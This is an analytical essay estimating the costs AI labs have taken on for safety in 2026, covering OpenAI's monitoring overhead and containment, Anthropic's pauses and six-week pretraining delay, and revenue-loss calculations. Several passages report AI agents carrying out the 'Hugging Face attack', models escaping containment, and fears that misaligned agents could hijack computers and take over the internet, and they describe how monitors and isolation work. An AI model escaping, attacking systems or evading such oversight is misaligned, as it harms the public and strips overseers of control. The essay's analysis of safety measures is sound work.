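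### Monitoring and the compute moved to safety

OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers. The percentage applies only to monitored inference, meaning running a model to produce output, and it varies a lot with the type of work. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* warns against reading it as 20 percent of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. Constantin reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring.

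The system first uses detectors that need little compute to check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. Suspicious cases go to AI agents and, if necessary, to more capable ones. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all use of Astra, and for reinforcement learning and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

On some of its work, OpenAI is therefore accepting twice the 10 percent performance tax that Leike thought could be prohibitive. But he was thinking of a tax that customers would notice. OpenAI's customers don't pay this extra cost, and much of the monitored work is internal.

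By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. If monitoring covers all of that use, it adds about $120 per researcher per day, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than the prices it charges.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its total computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. Some of this compute must also be part of the monitoring overhead, so the two percentages shouldn't be added. If the whole shift went to monitoring at a 20 percent overhead, the monitored work would use between 25 and 50 percent of OpenAI's compute. That seems possible, because reinforcement learning involves running the model many times.

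OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $17 billion in 2025. If that approximates a year's compute bill, a shift of 5 to 10 percent would be worth $0.85 billion to $1.7 billion a year, and the 2026 bill is probably higher. Chen's range can be compared with the 20 percent of compute that OpenAI pledged in 2023 only if the chips are doing alignment research, and he didn't say how many of them are.

OpenAI has also reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. The cost can't be estimated without the number of engineers and the length of the transfer, and the report is weaker evidence than a figure the company has published.

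### Anthropic's August pause and November delay

When OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Less than two weeks later, on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic also reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to other work in August.

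Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, if similarly misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce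 the danger.

The essay committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, but not to any particular delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

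According to the Russian magazine Profile, Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale work on the model is continuing and should recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

The essay also said that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects, mostly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, as Mathur reports. If the total is 150 people and each costs $1 million a year, they cost $150 million a year, or about $17 million for six weeks. The bigger loss is probably the work they would have done on Claude's capabilities, especially the work of the senior leaders.

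For 14 days after Anthropic trains a new model that advances the frontier, researchers can't use it to help make future models more capable. They can use it for safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use, and they can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 10 percent faster, the wait sets research back by about 1.4 days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would set research back by 6 to 9 days on the same assumption.

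Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This pause has had less attention than the other new measures, but it could cost the most. If Anthropic has a finished model waiting, it could already be losing sales, whereas the pretraining delay affects sales only when the next model comes out late. But the site is a weak source, and its account omits the length of the pause and the models affected.

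### Google, Meta and xAI

Google kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, one of the developments that led Amodei to call for a slowdown.

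Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have also called for a slower pace, according to Newsroom America. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body, which they hope to set up by early 2027. None of this has visibly delayed a Google model. Google released four models in about five weeks, which shows that OpenAI and Anthropic held models back while a direct competitor was still releasing them. The pace doesn't prove that Google tested its models badly, since it may have finished most of the work earlier.

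Meta's record is mixed. In August, PYMNTS ran the headline "OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas." A month later, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, though he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August and doesn't appear to have announced a pause.

### What the labs have paid so far

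The table sorts the measures by their status at the start of December 2026. "Paid" means the lab had already given something up, "announced" means it had committed to doing so, and "described" means there is too little detail to check the claim or estimate what the lab gave up. Even the "paid" items rest mostly on the labs' own statements.

| Measure | Status | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
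| Two-week training pause, and largest run on hold until 28 August | Paid | Alignment, security and monitoring |
| September halt to training and tool use | Paid, length unknown | Mostly containment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra not released | Paid | Alignment |
| About 20 percent more compute for monitored work | Paid, on OpenAI's estimate | Monitoring |
| 5 to 10 percent of compute moved | Described | Safety in general |
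| A quarter of production engineers moved | Described | Security |
| Safety documents before training runs | Described | Alignment and containment |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Higher-risk training environments paused | Paid | Alignment and security |
| About 150 product engineers moved | Described | Unclear |
| Dozens of technical staff moved | Paid | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |
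| More than 100 others to move | Announced | The same |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Partly paid | Alignment and security |
| 14-day wait before capability research | Announced | Mostly alignment |
| General releases on hold | Announced | Misuse safeguards |
| Revenue and lead given up in the past | Described | Unspecified |

The last row refers to Amodei's claim that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

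Only the cancelled release is purely a matter of alignment. Much of Anthropic's other work protects it from outsiders. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, built restricted computing clusters, and begun replacing other companies' software with its own. This work would be worth doing even if Claude were perfectly aligned, because someone could still steal the weights. Some of the reassigned product engineers may also be working on reliability, such as preventing outages, which any company with paying customers needs.

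Containment is harder to classify. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The methods come from computer security, but the threat is the model itself. OpenAI says it relies heavily on these barriers during research because it can't yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm. A lab with a reliable way to align its models could presumably do without some of them, so containment is needed partly because alignment is unsolved. Counting it as ordinary security would understate the cost of alignment.

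### Pricing the six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is the easiest of these costs to price because it has a definite length. One way is to ask how much progress in capability it represents. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. Six weeks of progress at that rate is

15 × 6/52 = 1.7 points.

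For comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. The six-week delay therefore amounts to about a tenth of that improvement. The loss could be larger if Anthropic is moving faster than the trend. METR recently estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At 30 points a year, six weeks of progress would be 3.5 points.

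The delay matters more, though, when measured against a lab's lead over its rivals. Amodei called it very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and between 12 and 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Anthropic could therefore lose first place because of a delay that looks minor on a chart of capability.

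The other way is to estimate lost sales. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.9 billion in the third quarter, according to the accounts it published before its share sale. Its yearly rate of revenue therefore rose from $32.6 billion to $67.6 billion. The midpoints of the two periods are four and a half months apart, so the yearly rate rose by about $7.8 billion a month.

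Suppose that sales keep growing by the same amount each month, and that the delay shifts all of this growth back by six weeks, or 1.4 months. Once the shift takes effect, Anthropic's yearly rate of revenue is always lower than it would have been by

$7.8 billion × 1.4 = $10.9 billion.

Over a full year it would therefore lose about $11 billion in revenue.

| Assumption | Revenue lost in a year |
|---|---|
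| All growth comes six weeks later | $10.9 billion |
| Only half of the growth depends on new models | $5.5 billion |
| The same, and Anthropic makes up two of the six weeks | $3.6 billion |

The $11 billion is an upper bound for this pattern of growth, because it is calculated as if every new sale depended on the next model arriving on time. Anthropic can still find new customers for its existing models, and it expects to recover part of the delay before release. During the delay, it can use some of the pretraining chips to serve customers. The lost profit would also be smaller than the lost revenue, because Anthropic would save the cost of serving those sales.

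The bound could fail in two ways. A rival could win customers during the gap and keep them, so that the loss outlasts the delay. Sales could also keep doubling about every four months, as they have recently, in which case a six-week delay would reduce revenue at any given date by about a fifth. Few companies of Anthropic's size could keep growing that fast for another year.

The lowest figure in the table is about 30 times $119 million, the middle estimate of Anthropic's yearly safety payroll. If these assumptions are roughly right, counting only safety staff and grants leaves out most of what the company is now giving up. But some of the six-week delay is for security, and Anthropic hasn't said how much is for alignment.

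### Willingness to pay, repair or positioning

The labs may be willing to give up this much for safety. They may also have been repairing damage after incidents that left them little choice, or trying to improve their standing before new regulation and, in Anthropic's case, a share sale. A lab can have all of these motives at once, so it is more useful to ask which best explains each decision.

Most of what OpenAI did in August and September was repair. Its first pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and its September pause came within days of another escape. According to Newsroom America, citing the New York Times, OpenAI employees had warned executives, including the company's president, Greg Brockman, months before the attack that nobody was properly monitoring models during training. If the report is right, OpenAI could have funded monitoring earlier but chose to do so only after the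 lack of it had caused a public disaster.

That would also support critics who want the labs to act before something goes wrong. Adler has complained about ad hoc slowdowns, and David Robinson has objected to a reactive safety culture.

Chen rejects the idea that OpenAI is on the defensive. He told MIT Technology Review that the known escapes were accidents from a single cluster of activity in May and June, and that they involved the same few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI has since dropped. A spokesperson said the company recognised that it needed to move faster on security, had slowed development, and had held back models that didn't meet its standards. The September escape weakens Chen's explanation, because it happened after OpenAI had introduced new safeguards. OpenAI has done more than fix one faulty test, though. It now monitors all its training runs, which uses compute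 even when nothing goes wrong.

The cancelled release also fits the repair explanation less well. OpenAI found the problems in its own tests, before the model had harmed anyone. thezvi credited the company for cancelling and for being open about it, and thought the news was good on balance, though he would have preferred a model that didn't need cancelling. Given Altman's comment about the normal course of business, product quality may explain the decision as well as safety does.

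Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that a lab is willing to make sacrifices for safety. Amodei said that no incident at the company, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. This is true only in a narrow sense, since his September essay cited the attack by OpenAI's agents as a reason to slow down and mentioned milder incidents at Anthropic. Still, four months had passed since the attack, Google was releasing models quickly, and nobody was forcing Anthropic to wait.

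The 2026 delay has a precedent. Anthropic finished the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing, partly because Amodei didn't want to start a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. At the time, the company had about 50 employees, no public shareholders and no need to impress a regulator. That makes it harder to dismiss the 2026 delay as public relations, although founders may behave differently once their company is listed.

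The case that the delay was strategic positioning rests mostly on timing. Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record on 19 November, raising $81 billion according to ABC News, and published the essay 11 days later. Amodei presented the delay and the other measures as first steps towards following the laws he was proposing. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that rules of this kind would let the established labs write the law and shut out competitors. If he is right, a six-week delay may be a small sacrifice for Anthropic to make for influence over those rules.

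But a company trying to raise its share price would have announced good news before selling shares, and Anthropic had already sold them. Its September essay came before the sale and could have improved its reputation with investors, but Anthropic announced no comparable delay in it. Favourable regulation was also uncertain, because President Trump had rejected calls to slow down. OpenAI's behaviour is even harder to explain by a share sale, since Altman had ruled one out for 2026.

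Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on 30 November, the day the essay appeared. The rise is poor evidence that investors thought the delay would cost little or would help the company, because the price was already swinging. It had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November and recovered to $91.88 before the essay appeared, so the rise may just have been a continuation of those swings.

Zvi Mowshowitz has a mixed view of Anthropic's claim that it gives up revenue for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, events force its decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see. He also thinks the standards Anthropic hopes other labs will copy are still far too low, so a lab could make a real sacrifice to meet them and remain unsafe.

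Both companies have been fairly open about how far they are willing to slow down. Chen said that OpenAI wouldn't put itself far behind the frontier, and told MIT Technology Review, "We're not going to shoot ourselves in the foot." Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The six-week delay is well within those limits. If the safety work isn't finished by January and a rival has just released a better model, Anthropic will face a harder choice between extending the delay and keeping up with its competitors.
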